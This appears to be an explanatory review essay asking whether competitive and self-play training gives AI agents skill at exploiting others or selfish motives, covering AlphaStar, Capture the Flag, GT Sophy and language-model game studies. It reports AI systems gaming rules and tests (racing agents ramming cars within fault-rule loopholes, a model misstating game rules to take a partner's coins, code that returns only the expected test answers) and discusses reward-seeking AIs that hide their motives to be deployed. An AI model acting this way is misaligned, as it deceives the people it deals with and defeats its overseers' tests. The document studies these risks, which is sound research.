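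Baker and colleagues used five new tasks to test what else the hide-and-seek agents had learned. They compared these agents with agents that started from scratch and agents that had trained to explore. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both groups on three tasks, which involved locking boxes, remembering locations and moving boxes to marked sites. They did slightly worse than the explorers at counting hidden boxes. They also learned to build a shelter around an object more slowly than agents starting from scratch, even though hiders build shelters in hide-and-seek.

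The researchers call the differences "not drastic". They suggest that the agents reused general perceptual features they had learned, but that their skills were too closely tied to hide-and-seek to reuse easily. Most of these tests involved further training, so they measure how quickly an agent learns something new rather than what it can already do. None of the tasks included an opponent with a weakness to find.

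### Language models trained on games

Language models offer a better chance of finding broad transfer because they aren't limited to one game. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained small open models on noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game. The same model played both sides, with instructions saying which player it was, and earned reward only from the result. They then tested the trained models on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and general reasoning. As a control, they trained copies to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model.

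| Model | Before training | Imitating expert games | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

*Average benchmark score, per cent.*

Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the first model's score to 43.4, almost as high as training on all three games did. The gains were smallest for the last two models, which had already received further training in reasoning or following instructions.

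Self-play also worked better than training against fixed opponents. Models that faced random players collapsed, and models that faced a fixed language model improved at first and then levelled off. The model trained against Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite raised its win rate from 0 to 62.5 per cent, while the self-play model kept winning about half its games against a recent copy of itself. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model with the fixed opponent was exploiting static patterns. Its reasoning improved less than the self-play model's, which supports their view, although the rising win rate alone could equally mean that it was playing better in general. When an opponent keeps improving, a trick that works only on its current version stops being rewarded.

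The self-play model also improved at three games it hadn't practised, but much of the improvement may have come from learning to follow the rules and answer in the right format. Against Gemini-2.0-Flash, Qwen3-4B-Base won 0.2 per cent of games of Pig, a dice game, before self-play training and 99.8 per cent after it. The standard instruction-following version, which had no self-play training, won 97.6 per cent. Across all six games, that version averaged 57.6 per cent, close to the self-play model's 59.5.

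Liu and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 to look for shared patterns of reasoning in the models' games and mathematics. Late in training, the models worked through cases one by one in 72 per cent of games and 71 per cent of mathematical solutions. They calculated expected values in 78 per cent of games but only 28 per cent of solutions. The "pattern recognition" category includes both a suggestion to exploit a poker opponent who calls aggressively and the observation that three consecutive whole numbers always add up to a multiple of three. The category is so broad that we can learn little about skill at reading opponents from its growth in mathematics.

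*GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to games written by a language model. A second model independently programmed each game from the same description, and the researchers rejected the game if the two versions gave different winners. The final set, including SPIRAL's three games, had 29 families of games with 336 variants. The models first imitated a larger model, Qwen3-32B, playing against itself, and then trained by self-play. Control models imitated Qwen3-32B on other material.

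| Training of Qwen3-4B-Base | Average score on 13 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5 |
| Imitation: generated games with the reasoning removed | 28.8 |
| Imitation: SPIRAL's three games | 60.6 |
| Imitation: reasoning problems that aren't games | 60.8 |
| Imitation: generated games | 62.5 |
| Imitation of generated games, then self-play | 64.9 |

The controls suggest that competition contributed only a small part of the improvement. Imitation accounted for 17 of the 19.4 points gained, and imitating the teacher on ordinary reasoning problems worked almost as well. Self-play added between 0.3 and 2.8 points on the four models tested. One of them, Mistral-Nemo-Instruct, scored 53.7 with ordinary reasoning problems but only 48.8 with generated games and self-play together.

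Increasing the number of game families from 4 to 23, with the amount of training data held fixed, raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base from 59.1 to 63.5. Varied games thus seem to help with general reasoning much as varied opponents help within a single game.

### Can language models work out an opponent?

Better reasoning doesn't guarantee skill at finding an opponent's weaknesses. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) tested that skill directly with a 50-round game in which two players each choose one of two actions. The seeker gains a point if the choices match and loses one if they differ, and the hider does the reverse. The opponents are programs with known rules, so the researchers can calculate what each one predicts and how likely it is to choose each action.

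One model trained by reinforcement learning could exploit a simple habit but had little success against opponents that adapt. It averaged +38 as seeker and +33 as hider against a program that repeats winning moves and changes losing ones, but only about +1 in either role against a program that models how its opponent learns. It lost to GPT-5.4, an older OpenAI model, by 9 and 18 points.

The model's play improved without accurate predictions. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on recorded games to choose good moves, which improved its results in both roles against the program that models learning. But when they asked the trained model how likely the opponent was to choose each action, its estimates were less accurate than always guessing 50 per cent. In a two-action game, a player only needs to know which action is more likely, so it can win even when its probabilities are badly wrong.

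When GPT-5.4 had to estimate an opponent's beliefs from past play, it chose the best action in 67 per cent of 54 decisions. When the researchers supplied the correct beliefs, it chose the best action in 96 per cent. The sample is small and the game very simple, but the result suggests that the model had more trouble finding the weakness than using it.

### A wider skill serves any motive

These studies measure ability, so they don't show whether training changed a model's willingness to exploit others. Their tasks can't reveal this, because a mathematics problem involves nobody to exploit and a zero-sum game rewards exploitation whatever the player's motives. Two models could gain ten points on the same benchmarks even if one had become more ruthless and the other had only become better at working through cases. Researchers need to run social-preference tests before and after training to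 tell them apart. In these tests, a model chooses between its own gain and someone else's.

A more general skill at finding weaknesses still matters because it gives a model more opportunities to act on its motives, whatever they are. Suppose 100 customers each make a costly mistake, and a model notices 20 of the mistakes and takes advantage of a tenth of those, exploiting two customers. If training raises the number it notices to 80 and leaves its willingness to exploit them unchanged, it exploits eight. With the same improvement, a model that always warned customers about the mistakes it noticed would help 80 people instead of 20.

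Counting only exploited customers wouldn't show whether the first model had become greedier or just better at noticing mistakes. A fairer test would tell the model about the mistake both before and after training, much as Xie and colleagues told GPT-5.4 its opponent's beliefs. If the trained model still took advantage more often, better detection couldn't explain the difference.

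## Can selection for winning build motives into an agent?

Competition can make an agent better at finding weaknesses without making it more inclined to exploit them. If competition also gives the agent a motive to do so, it must do this through selection. Reinforcement learning strengthens the actions that led to wins, and some systems also replace their least successful agents with copies of the most successful ones. Both processes preserve whatever accompanies winning, which may or may not include motives.

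The philosopher Elliott Sober explained the difficulty in *The Nature of Selection* (1984) with a child's toy, a cylinder of balls divided by shelves whose holes get smaller towards the bottom. Shaking the toy lets only the smallest balls, which are all green, reach the bottom. In Sober's terms, there is selection *for* small size, because size lets a ball through, but only selection *of* green balls, because their colour doesn't help them fall.

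A league selects for whatever helps agents win. If the winners have a motive to take advantage of others, that motive may have helped them win, or it may have accompanied another trait that did.

Even when selection favours a motive, that motive is seldom a desire to be selected. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argue that organisms carry out adaptations instead of pursuing fitness. Hunger is an example, and Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* uses it as an analogy for AI. Selection shaped our ancestors to care a lot about getting enough food, but a hungry person wants a meal, not descendants. Selection for winning might similarly leave an agent wanting something that usually came before a win in training, such as a large army.

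*Two notions of a goal* questions whether the comparison with evolution helps much, because people are born with very few goals and learn most of them from feedback during their lives. But evolution may have shaped what counts as good feedback. Researchers have built AI systems with the same two levels, in which an outer process selects the rewards and each agent learns from them.

### Evolving the rewards

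In *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto distinguished between the reward an agent learns from and the fitness a designer judges it by. In one experiment, a simulated animal could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and its fitness counted only the time it spent without hunger. When the researchers searched for the rewards that led to the highest fitness, the best ones also favoured not being thirsty, even though thirst didn't count towards fitness.

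DeepMind used the same idea on a much larger scale in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018). The agents played Capture the Flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two try to carry each other's flag back to their own base. Tagging an opponent sends them back to base and makes them drop any flag they are carrying. The team with more captures after five minutes wins.

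Agents that received a reward only for the result learned nothing, because each match had 4,500 steps and only one result. The researchers therefore gave each agent its own internal rewards for 13 events, such as picking up the flag, tagging an opponent or seeing the other team capture a flag. They decided which events were good and which were bad, but the sizes of the rewards started at random values between 0.1 and 10.

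Thirty agents then trained together on two levels. On the inner level, reinforcement learning adjusted each agent's network so that the agent collected more of its own internal reward. On the outer level, the system periodically compared one agent with another. If one was clearly stronger, the weaker agent copied the stronger one's network, 13 rewards and learning settings. Each copied value then had a 5 per cent chance of changing by 20 per cent, up or down. The agents played at least 1,000 games between such changes, and about 450,000 games in all.

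Early in training, the agents had a large reward for picking up the opponents' flag. This reward later shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for when the opponents captured a flag both doubled, which takes about four increases of 20 per cent. Quake's standard points system has no such penalty. Towards the end of training, the agents also defended their own base more, which fits the larger penalty.

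The finished agents won more often than strong human players. Two professional games testers practised against a fixed pair of them for twelve hours and still won only 25 per cent of games on new maps. To see what the evolved rewards contributed, we can look at a test without opponents, in which two copies of an agent collected flags on unfamiliar maps:

| Training | Rewards | Flags per match |
|---|---|---|
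| Self-play | Quake's points | 9 |
| Population of 30 | Quake's points | 14 |
| Population of 30 | Evolved | 23 |
| Population of 30, with a network that works at two speeds | Evolved | 37 |

The second and third rows differ only in their rewards, so evolving the rewards increased the score by almost two thirds. But with no opponents to tag, this test can't show whether the larger tagging reward helped.

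### Did a taste for tagging evolve?

The larger tagging reward could have spread without causing any wins, because an agent that copied a winner took everything at once. An equation by the geneticist George Price makes this precise. Let z be the size of an agent's tagging reward and w the number of agents in the next round that descend from it, counting the agent itself if it survives. The average value of z then changes by

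Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w · Δz) / w̄,

where a bar means an average. The first term is large when agents with a high z leave more descendants. The second covers changes that happen during copying.

Suppose ten of the 30 agents have a tagging reward of 2 and the other twenty have a reward of 1, for an average of 1.33. If ten of the twenty copy the larger reward exactly, the average rises to 1.67. The equation gives this answer whether the larger reward caused the wins or just belonged to agents that aimed better. It therefore measures selection of the reward but cannot establish selection for it, which requires that the reward caused the wins. To establish that, researchers would have to change only the tagging reward and train the agents again. Jaderberg and colleagues instead compared whole sets of rewards.

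The designers made the reward for tagging positive from the start, so the liking for tagging didn't come from evolution either. Because changes of 20 per cent can never make a positive number negative, no agent could have evolved a reward for sparing its opponents.

Still, this is the clearest case of selection building something like a motive into a game-playing agent. If desiring something means treating it as a reward, as Timothy Schroeder holds, these agents had desires inherited from earlier winners. Each agent's network also received its latest internal reward as an input and learned to predict future ones. But the network chose its actions directly, so a finished agent might tag opponents out of habit. Jaderberg and colleagues didn't test whether agents would stop tagging if it no longer helped. Even a desire to tag opponents wouldn't be a desire to take advantage of weak ones, because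 the rewards for tagging depended on whether the opponent was carrying the flag, not on how well the opponent played.

### How designers tuned a racing agent's aggression

Designers can also adjust rewards by hand. Sony trained an agent, GT Sophy, to race against expert players of the driving game Gran Turismo Sport. Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes how hard it was to make the agent competitive without making it a menace to other drivers.

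The first version received a penalty for every collision, including those other drivers caused, and was sometimes too timid. When the team made the penalties very large, the agent pulled off the road, waited for the other cars to pass and then drove alone. The team next tried to penalise only the collisions the agent had caused. Every version of these rules had loopholes, and the agents learned to hit opponents without being at fault under them. A week before their first event against top players, the agents were ramming cars out of the way in tests, and the game's developers warned that officials would throw the agents out.

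The solution was to combine a small penalty for any contact with larger ones for serious cases. The penalty for hitting a car from behind grew with the square of the difference in speed, so doubling the difference quadrupled the penalty. On one track, the agents also received a penalty for collisions they had probably caused. At the event, they committed two collision offences and received one warning, while the human drivers committed one offence.

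The agents' behaviour also depended on their training opponents. Agents that had raced only against the game's built-in drivers caused many collisions when they met GT Sophy. Agents that had trained against accident-prone opponents learned to stay away from other cars, which made them uncompetitive. Training against aggressive rivals therefore does not always make agents more aggressive.

Each version's behavior was simply the product of its penalties and opponents, though an observer could easily have described the versions as a coward, a bully and a good sport. The agents that found the loopholes drove into people whenever the rules didn't penalize it, so they hadn't learned to care about fair racing. But Sony retrained its agents after each change, so we don't know how a finished agent would have reacted if collisions had suddenly stopped being penalized.

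### What could an AlphaStar exploiter inherit?

AlphaStar's exploiters received the same reward for winning throughout the 44 days of training, unlike the Capture the Flag agents, whose evolving rewards Vinyals and colleagues mention as related work. Anything that built up from one exploiter to the next therefore had to be in the network's weights.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. AlphaStar's main exploiters met the first condition, since they found different attacks. They failed the other two because the system saved a copy of each exploiter and then reset it to the same imitation network. Every exploiter had exactly one successor, whether or not it succeeded, and passed on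 nothing it had learned. In Price's equation, w (the number of successors) is therefore 1 for every exploiter, so the first term, which measures selection, is zero.

An exploiter that quickly beat the main agents trained for less time than one that kept losing, because its weights were reset as soon as it succeeded. The losing exploiter could train until the time limit.

The saved copies had a lasting effect only on the main agents, which learned to defend against them and which the system never reset. The main agents, which the exploiters were attacking, therefore had the networks with the longest history of competition.

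League exploiters are a partial exception. They had only a 25 per cent chance of being reset after each saved copy, so they lasted four training periods on average, and about 6 per cent survived ten saves in a row. A tendency could build up during such a run. But the system never copied a successful league exploiter over a less successful one, so the tendency would come from one agent learning for longer rather than from selection among agents.

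Hendrycks argues that later AIs resemble earlier ones even when developers train them from scratch, because developers reuse designs, data and training environments that worked well. AlphaStar's exploiters shared all of these whether they won or lost, so this reuse did not spread the winners' traits. A trait could build up this way only if developers chose the next set-up based on which exploiters had done best. In TStarBot-X, by contrast, new exploiters could start from the weights of promising earlier ones, which could carry traits over.

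Resets don't prevent an exploiter from forming a motive between them. A main exploiter had about a day of reinforcement learning, which may have been enough for it to favour winning in some minimal sense. But each exploiter had to develop any such motive from scratch, so there is no reason to expect later ones to favour winning more strongly than earlier ones.

### Does competition favour selfish AIs?

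Hendrycks is mainly interested in a larger population, all the AI systems that companies and armed forces choose, modify and copy. He argues that competition will make the most influential of them selfish, meaning that they will behave in ways that help them spread, often at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs that other males have fathered. This behaviour spreads because the mothers then mate again sooner, even if the lions know nothing about fitness.

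Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The rival's agent has more options. It may rarely use them, but it does better whenever an undetected crime would be profitable. The rival then grows, or other companies copy its agent, and the weaker rule spreads. Hendrycks doesn't think generosity would survive this process, since agents that exploit generous ones tend to outperform them.

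One objection is that people do much of the selecting, and they often select against selfishness. Dog breeders have favoured gentle animals for centuries, and Sony changed its racing agents because officials would have disqualified them for bad behaviour. Hendrycks accepts that usefulness helps an AI to spread, but replies that appearing useful helps too. People can only select on what they notice, and in one small example, GT Sophy's agents satisfied the rules about fault and still hit other cars. His argument gives a good reason to expect some pressure towards selfish behaviour wherever it is profitable and hard to detect, but it doesn't establish how strong that pressure is compared with the demand for honest products.

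The argument is weaker as a prediction about motives. Hendrycks defines selfishness by behaviour, yet he also concludes that the most influential AIs will have "no motivation to cooperate with humans". This doesn't follow, because an agent could behave selfishly from habit, on orders or through a mistaken belief. Even an agent with no motive to cooperate may have no motive to exploit anyone. His best reply is probably that intentions don't matter much to the victims, since someone who loses a job or savings to an AI is no better off if the AI didn't mean to take them.

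### An incentive that ordinary training left hidden

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether selection among agents can change behaviour when the reward stays the same. In one test, an agent repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
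| Cooperated last time | +0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the reward in the next round by 1. An agent that always defects averages −0.5 a round, while one that always cooperates averages 0. The researchers wanted agents that ignore the future, so they trained each agent to maximise only its current reward. With an ordinary learning algorithm, the agents learned to defect, as intended.

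The researchers then added population-based training, the method DeepMind used for Capture the Flag. At regular intervals, the system replaced the worst fifth of the agents with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the agents now often learned to cooperate. The rewards and the short-sighted learning rule hadn't changed, but agents that had been cooperating tended to score better, so the system copied them.

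Krueger and colleagues call an incentive present if a behaviour would improve performance, revealed if the learner would learn that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the learner actually behaves that way. The incentive to cooperate was present from the start, but only selection across the population revealed it. When the researchers moved agents between copies of the game, so that the benefit of cooperating went to a different agent, cooperation fell to almost the original level in most cases.

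In a simulated news service, recommendation systems trained in a population predicted users' clicks better, but they also changed users' interests more and drove away more types of user. Above 60 per cent accuracy, they caused more of these changes than ordinary systems with the same accuracy. Moving the systems between groups of users didn't solve the problem here.

These results support Hendrycks's important claim that selection among agents can produce behaviour the designers tried to avoid. They don't show that selection produces selfishness, since in the prisoner's dilemma it made agents forgo an immediate gain. Training without a population can also reveal such an incentive. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, kept cooperating in three of five runs.

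The results also don't show that selection created a motive. Each agent in the main version of the test had one adjustable number, which set its probability of defecting. The agent could not represent the future, let alone want anything from it. So an agent can pursue an incentive, in Krueger and colleagues' sense, without having a motive.

### Is reward the goal?

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues against assuming that an agent trained by reinforcement learning will want reward. Reward changes the network during training by strengthening whatever computations led to it. If those computations amount to wanting anything, the agent may want something quite different from reward.

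Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward. In his example, the task is to eat pizza, and a reward optimizer would rather get the reward and skip the pizza. An AlphaStar exploiter never had such a choice, because it received +1 whenever it won and never otherwise, so its training gave it no particular reason to prefer the reward to the win.

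Turner limits his argument to policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust the probabilities of actions. AlphaStar used such a method. The question *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer gwern disagrees and thinks reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. The objection is most convincing for systems that plan by searching for the actions with the highest predicted reward, because they use reward to choose what to do.

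Language models pose another problem for Turner's view. A StarCraft network has no concept of reward when training begins, but a language model has already been trained on text about reinforcement learning. If it sometimes reasons about how to score well, and that reasoning leads to better scores, training can strengthen it. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, partly for this reason, but he still doesn't expect it to arise spontaneously.

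### AIs that seek whatever gets them selected

Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, take the possibility more seriously. Their *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) extends the idea of a reward-seeking AI to a wider family of AIs that want to be selected or want something that leads directly to selection. A fitness-seeker might want a high reward on its current task, want training to reinforce each of its actions, or want its developers to deploy it. It would be an exception to the rule that organisms carry out adaptations without pursuing fitness.

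Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) gives two reasons to expect such motives. First, the motives are simple goals that work across many training tasks. Second, current models already take shortcuts to score well, such as writing code that only returns the answers a test expects. In reply to the second reason, Turner argues that a model can find an unintended way to pass a test without caring about the reward.

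*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) explains why this dispute is hard to settle. A coding model that earns reward for passing tests might pass them because it wants reward, because it wants long-term power and passing will lead its developers to deploy it, or because it has a collection of narrow habits that work on each type of test. If models with these different motivations behave identically in training, they receive the same reward, and selection can't favour one over another. The paper therefore gives weight to other influences, such as what the model learned before reinforcement learning and how simple each motive is to represent.

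A general motive to score well has one advantage over a set of habits. Old habits may not help with a new type of task, but a model with the general motive can work out what to do if it can tell what would score well. Training on varied tasks should therefore strengthen the general motive. The best reply is that training may not be that varied, and if developers use only a few kinds of reward, one narrow habit for each may be enough. This reply is especially strong for a StarCraft exploiter, which trained on a single game with a single kind of reward.

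Developers can test a model by offering it a high reward for doing something plainly harmful. A strict reward-seeker will accept, revealing its motive. Such tests select against reward-seekers, but they may favour a model that wants to be deployed and hides its motives. Redwood Research, which describes its analysis as speculative, also suggests that fitness-seeking may be unstable, because one copy of a model could acquire a more ambitious goal while in use and spread it through shared memory.

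A fitness-seeker would be selfish in a narrow way, caring about its own current task and readily reporting another copy of itself in return for reward. It would take advantage of people only when it expected this to help it get selected. Suppose an AI sells used cars and its training rewards profit. A fitness-seeker would learn to hide faults from buyers, and so would an AI that likes taking advantage of them. If the developers instead rewarded the buyers' satisfaction a year later, the fitness-seeker would start pointing out the faults. The AI that likes taking advantage of buyers would still be tempted to hide them, even if this lowered its score somewhat.

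## Does training a language model to exploit one partner make it selfish elsewhere?

In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. Each earns 3 points for the round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player gets nothing. An agent trained on this game can learn opposite behaviour from different partners, even if its reward is always its own score.

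| Agent's policy | Score against an unconditional cooperator | Score against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 30 |
| Always defect | 50 | 14 |
| Defect once, then adapt | 48 | 29 |

Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Over ten rounds, an agent that always defects against it earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. An agent that always cooperates earns 30. The best possible score is 32, which comes from cooperating until the last round and then defecting.

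The same reward therefore favours defecting against the unconditional cooperator but cooperating with tit-for-tat, at least until the last round. The agent that defects isn't necessarily greedier than the one that cooperates, because each does what earns it the most points.

The policy in the last row defects in the first round and cooperates in the second. If the partner cooperates in the second round, it evidently doesn't retaliate, so the agent defects from then on. Otherwise the agent keeps cooperating. If half of the training partners always cooperate and half play tit-for-tat, this policy averages 38.5 points, compared with 32 for always defecting and 30 for always cooperating. A mixed population can thus reward an agent for checking whether a partner tolerates exploitation, and this behavior is closer to an exploitative disposition than defecting every time.

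### The same reward with different partners

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, found a similar contrast in real models. In their game Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins in each round. Each player holds rock, paper or scissors, which the other can't see. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players send each other a message, then simultaneously say how many coins they want. If together they ask for more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to their requests. Players who are honest about their hands and let the winner take all the coins average 50 points each per round, while players who both ask for all the coins average 27.5.

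The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model that they set to reason only briefly. The small model's reward was its own score. After about 50 training steps, it began to exploit its partner, whose score fell. Sometimes it misstated the rules, for example by claiming that its scissors beat the partner's rock and that it should therefore get more coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this.

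A new agent with the same selfish reward couldn't exploit a frozen partner that punished greed and went back to cooperating once the other player did. It learned to cooperate instead. The partner was trained with a method called Advantage Alignment. When an agent has been doing well, the method strengthens actions that also benefit the other player, and when the agent has been doing badly, the method weakens them.

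Qwen, Llama and Gemma models trained against copies of themselves all ended up playing greedily in all three of the games that Piche and colleagues used, and didn't discover this kind of reciprocity. One game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the researchers left out the game's name and called the moves A and B, so that the models couldn't just recall what they had read about it. The models cooperated more at the start of training than at the end.

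An agent can learn to defect even against a partner that reciprocates. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) rewarded Gemma2-2b, a small Google model, for its own score in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and it learned to defect against tit-for-tat. One possible reason is that defecting always earns more in the current round. In the example above, it earns 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. An agent learns the advantage of cooperating only if its training credits each move for its effect on later rounds.

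### More selfish answers outside the game

Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans (2025), in *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, tested whether a model that learns to defect in one game also becomes more selfish outside it. They used reinforcement learning to maximise a language model's payoff in the repeated prisoner's dilemma against a cooperative partner, and the model learned to defect. On three tests designed for people, its behaviour was then consistently more selfish and individualistic than before the training.

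One test was the Dictator Game, in which a player receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to someone who has no say. *Generative Agent-Based Models for Complex Systems Research* (2024), a review, describes an experiment in which a language model divided the money more fairly on average than people do.

Another was the Narcissistic Admiration and Rivalry Questionnaire, which asks how strongly people agree with statements about their own greatness and about their rivals.

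The third test, Social Value Orientation, measures how much weight a person gives to someone else's welfare compared with their own. The person chooses between several ways of dividing points. A common version of the test converts the choices into an angle,

arctan((O − 50) / (S − 50)),

where S is the average number of points the person keeps and O is the average number the other person gets. The table applies the formula to four possible divisions.

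| Points for self | Points for other | Angle | Usual label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 90° | Altruistic |
| 85 | 85 | 45° | Prosocial |
| 100 | 50 | 0° | Individualistic |
| 85 | 15 | −45° | Competitive |

A competitive person gives up 15 points to increase their lead over another person from 50 to 70. An individualistic person takes the most points available and ignores what the other person gets. If Jiao and colleagues use "individualistic" in this sense, their model came to give less weight to other people's points. It didn't necessarily come to prefer beating others, let alone taking advantage of their mistakes.

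This is the most direct evidence so far that training a language model to exploit one partner changes how it behaves elsewhere. The effect wasn't limited to opponents, since the recipient in the Dictator Game isn't one. But the recipient also makes no mistakes that the model could exploit, so the game measures only willingness to keep money, which is one part of an exploitative disposition.

The size of the shift also matters, since even a consistent shift can be small. A model that gave away 50 out of 100 points before training and 45 afterwards would have become more selfish, but few people would call it exploitative. A drop to zero would be much more worrying.

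It is also unclear how much of the change came from learning to exploit. Jiao and colleagues compared the trained model with the same model before training, so the difference includes every effect of the training. Rewarding a model with points, whatever its partner does, might teach it to treat any question with numbers as a problem of maximizing points.

There is some reason to suspect that it does. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, tested several OpenAI models on economic games. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, almost always cooperated. o3-mini and o4-mini, two small models designed for reasoning about science and code, almost never cooperated, though they did accept offers in a bargaining game. As far as we know, nobody had trained these two models to exploit a cooperative partner. Training on problems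 with right answers may have been enough to make them play like the self-interested agents in economics textbooks.

A better comparison would be a copy of the model that trained against tit-for-tat for equally long with the same reward and learned to cooperate. Suppose the original model gives away 50 points in the Dictator Game, the model trained to exploit gives away 20, and the copy trained against tit-for-tat gives away 25. Training for points in general would then account for 25 points of the 30-point drop, and learning to exploit for only 5. If the copy still gave away 50, learning to exploit would be the more likely cause of the whole drop.

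Other research has found that training a model on one kind of bad behaviour can affect its behaviour widely or narrowly. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports a wide effect, known as emergent misalignment. In *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, a model that learned through reinforcement learning to cheat on its tasks sometimes found new ways to cheat, but its behaviour hardly changed otherwise.

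### Do selfish answers reveal a selfish motive?

Jiao and colleagues suggest that their training shifted the model's "latent social preferences". The three tests provide different kinds of evidence for this. In the Dictator Game and the Social Value Orientation test, a model makes choices, although usually with imaginary money, while in the questionnaire it only describes itself. A person who admits to wanting their rivals to fail knows this from years of experience with their own desires. A language model may have no comparable self-knowledge, and agreeing with a statement doesn't commit it to acting that way.

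Researchers can also change a model's apparent values without training it. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) assigns a model a Social Value Orientation profile to steer its play in the centipede game. Two players share a pot that grows as long as they keep cooperating, and each can stop early to secure a larger share. People with more prosocial scores cooperate more in this game. If an assigned profile can steer a model's play, the model's score may reflect its current role rather than a lasting preference, though the score could still help predict what the model will do in that role.

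Lu and colleagues show how misleading it can be to infer preferences from choices. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, one player moves first and the other responds. They compared GPT-4o's choices with those of 112 people in an earlier experiment:

| | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates when moving first | 30% | 97% |
| Cooperates after the other player cooperates | 31% | 98% |
| Cooperates after the other player defects | 6% | 2% |
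| Expects the other player to cooperate when moving first | 33% | 53% |

People cooperated more when the payoffs made cooperation more worthwhile, but GPT-4o's choices hardly changed. Raising the value of a point from 50 cents to 5,000 dollars made no difference either. GPT-4o nearly always cooperated, even though it predicted that only about half of other players would.

The researchers summarised these choices, together with choices from two other games, using a formula for the value of a strategy:

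u = (1 − κ)A + κB − αE − βG.

A is the number of points the player expects to earn, and B is the number it would earn if the other player followed the same strategy. E is how far the player expects to fall behind, and G is how far it expects to get ahead. The weights α, β and κ stand for envy, guilt and a moral concern with what would happen if everyone acted the same way.

In one round of the game at the start of this section, if the player expects their partner to cooperate, cooperating is worth 3. Defecting earns 5, but its value is 5 − 4κ − 5β, because the player would earn only 1 if both defected and gets ahead of the partner by 5. With the estimates for people, β = 0.24 and κ = 0.10, defecting is worth 3.4. With those for GPT-4o, β = 0.61 and κ = 0.05, it is worth about 1.7. The formula therefore predicts that people will defect and GPT-4o will cooperate.

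Lu and colleagues caution that the weights are a compact description of the model's choices, without direct psychological meaning. GPT-4o's guilt weight is more than twice as large as people's, but they suggest that the model may simply follow a rule to cooperate whenever possible. The same caution applies when a model becomes more selfish, because its training may have replaced one simple rule with another, such as always keeping the money.

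Researchers could tell a selfish motive from a learned rule by changing the payoffs. If the Dictator Game returned two points to the model for every point it gave away, a model that favoured its own gain would give everything, while one that had learned to keep whatever it received would still keep it. Researchers would also need to vary the wording, because language models can respond differently when only the word order or formatting of a question changes.

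### Can games make a model less selfish?

If training on a game can make a model more selfish, a different reward might make it less so. Besides rewarding Gemma2-2b for its own score, Tennant and colleagues tried rewards based on moral theories. A utilitarian reward counted both players' points. A deontological reward was based on a rule of conduct and penalised the model for defecting against a partner who had just cooperated. Moral rewards could also make a model unlearn selfish play.

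Some of what the models learned carried over to four other games in which two players choose between two moves. But the model with the utilitarian reward cooperated even in a game where cooperating was harmful. A model that aimed at the highest total score would have chosen the other move there, so this one seems to have learned to cooperate at least partly out of habit.

*MoralReason* (2025) also objects that the test games are too similar to the training game to prove that a moral outlook generalises. The criticism is fair when the payoffs change but the model still picks one of two moves against one partner, and it applies to selfish training too. A model that keeps its money in the Dictator Game may do so because the game resembles the training exercise in having points and players, even though the rules are different.

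*Pedagogical Games* (2026) tests whether training on games changes how a language model behaves elsewhere. The model trained with moral rewards on games presented only as numbers, with no moral language. Afterwards, it took up to 35 per cent fewer harmful actions in interactive environments with unrelated content.

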